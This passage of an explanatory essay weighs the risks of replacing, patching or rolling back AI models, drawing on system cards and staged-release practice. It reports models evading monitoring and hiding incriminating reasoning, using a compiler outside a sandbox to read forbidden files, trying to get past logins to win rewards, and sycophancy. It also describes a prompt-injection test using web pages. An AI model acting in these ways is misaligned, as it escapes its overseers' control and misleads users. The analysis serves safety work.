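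The tests are also imperfect. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions per model, in which one AI model tested another in simulated situations and a judge model scored the tested model's behaviour. The company acknowledges limited coverage of very long runs and of several agents working together, two of the settings where ageing might matter most.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But Astra was better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information in it. It also sometimes evaded monitoring in tests that pushed it to do so. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a post on LessWrong, argues that some of the apparently better-aligned behaviour could be a warning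 sign. OpenAI points out that the evasion appeared mostly when Astra was instructed to evade. Even so, if a successor is harder to inspect, there is weaker evidence that it is safer than the model it replaces.

A successor trained in the same way may also share its predecessor's built-in faults. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 gives two examples:

- An outside tester gave the model a compiler that ran outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In one of thousands of trials, the model used the compiler to read files it should not have had access to. The tester then found that the previous model, Fable 5, had done the same.
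- Some training tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, and rewarded it for guessing one. When Anthropic tested its production models on similar tasks, every one of them tried to get past the login in every task.

Anthropic rated the sandbox incident low in severity, and the tester has since fixed the weakness. The login fault persisted partly because Anthropic had checked its training tasks with older models, which were not capable enough to find some of the loopholes.

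### Early failures, patches and staged release

The GPT-4o update fits the pattern of early failure, although the model did not improve by staying in use. Its faults stopped causing harm because OpenAI withdrew it.

Developers can patch the software around a model much sooner than its weights. *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of Anthropic's June 2026 card, reports regressions in how the model responded to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with these by changing the system prompt of its chat service, and left the correction in training to future releases. Customers who use the model through other software, with their own prompts, would not automatically receive such a patch. Anthropic's response to the login fault also came too late for the model that had the fault. About half of the computer-use training tasks rewarded cheating or made it possible, and Anthropic removed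 these tasks from later training runs.

Some early faults disappear within days, and others last until the next model. Without published incident rates per hour of use, we cannot tell whether the hazard of a typical new model falls after release, or how fast. Testing before release also removes some early failures from the record, as sea trials did for the Navy's submarines.

Staged release limits the damage from early faults by giving a new model to a few users first. Fox Business reported in *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities* that OpenAI began with selected enterprise customers and planned to extend access to paying ChatGPT users and outside developers in the following days. OpenAI also requires an alignment evaluation before its own staff use a model, and this evaluation can block the model.

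Suppose a hypothetical service has 100 million daily users, and its new model harms one in 10,000 of them each day. If the developer needs three days to notice and correct the fault, a full release harms 30,000 people, while a first stage limited to 1% of users harms 300. Staging works like the burn-in in the mixture example, except that the trial uses real customers.

A staged release does less against rare faults. If the model harms one user in 100 million each day, a week with 1% of users has only a 7% chance of revealing the fault. A short first stage will also miss a fault that takes months to appear. And a trial can reveal only what the developer measures. The GPT-4o update was already sycophantic in OpenAI's small trial, but the company was measuring approval, which flattery can raise. OpenAI has since said it will treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release and plans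 to add an optional "alpha" phase in some cases to collect direct comments from users.

### Going back to an older model

OpenAI could undo its update quickly because the previous version was still available. A term limit that removes the old model on the day its successor arrives would take away this option, so an operator with a fixed term would benefit from running both models for a while.

Restoring old weights may not undo all the effects of a fault. OpenAI saw cases where a user's saved memories made the sycophancy worse. A faulty model's notes can remain after the model is replaced, and in the takeover experiments several sound models continued what a drifting model had started.

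An older model can also be easier to attack. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 passes some requests to older Claude models when a filter detects a sensitive topic. Anthropic tested it with 1,100 attempts to plant malicious instructions in web pages, with the usual protections switched off. Older models handled 16% of the attempts but accounted for 21 of the 29 that succeeded. The attacks succeeded about 12% of the time against the older models and 0.9% of the time against Fable 5.1 itself.

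The comparison exaggerates the effect of age. The testers had developed the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, the version before the one that had nearly all of these failures, and the filter did not choose requests at random. On an outside benchmark, attacks failed about equally often against the older model and Fable 5.1. With the full safeguards on, none of the web-page attacks worked. A rollback is therefore a good remedy for a fault that the new model introduced, if the operator also restores or updates the older model's defences.

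The table sets out what each kind of replacement does, assuming that the operator changes nothing else at the same time.

| Replacement | What it clears | What it keeps | What it can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session reset | Drift and false beliefs in the current context | Weights, memory store, granted access and the results of past actions, such as a badly invested portfolio | Lost information about the task, and errors in a handoff note |
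| Memory reset | False notes and bad lessons, and saved skills if the reset includes them | Weights, current context and copies of a fault held by other agents | Lost facts and restrictions, such as an allergy or a spending limit |
| Restart of the same weights | Leaked memory and other decay in the serving software | Weights, plus any conversation and memory stored elsewhere | A short interruption |
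| Return to an older model | Built-in faults that the newer model introduced | Context and memory that the newer model wrote | The older model's own faults, older training data and exposure to known attacks |
| New model | Built-in faults that the new training has removed | Any context, memory and access it inherits, and faults from shared training methods | New built-in faults, and a poor match with the inherited context or memory |
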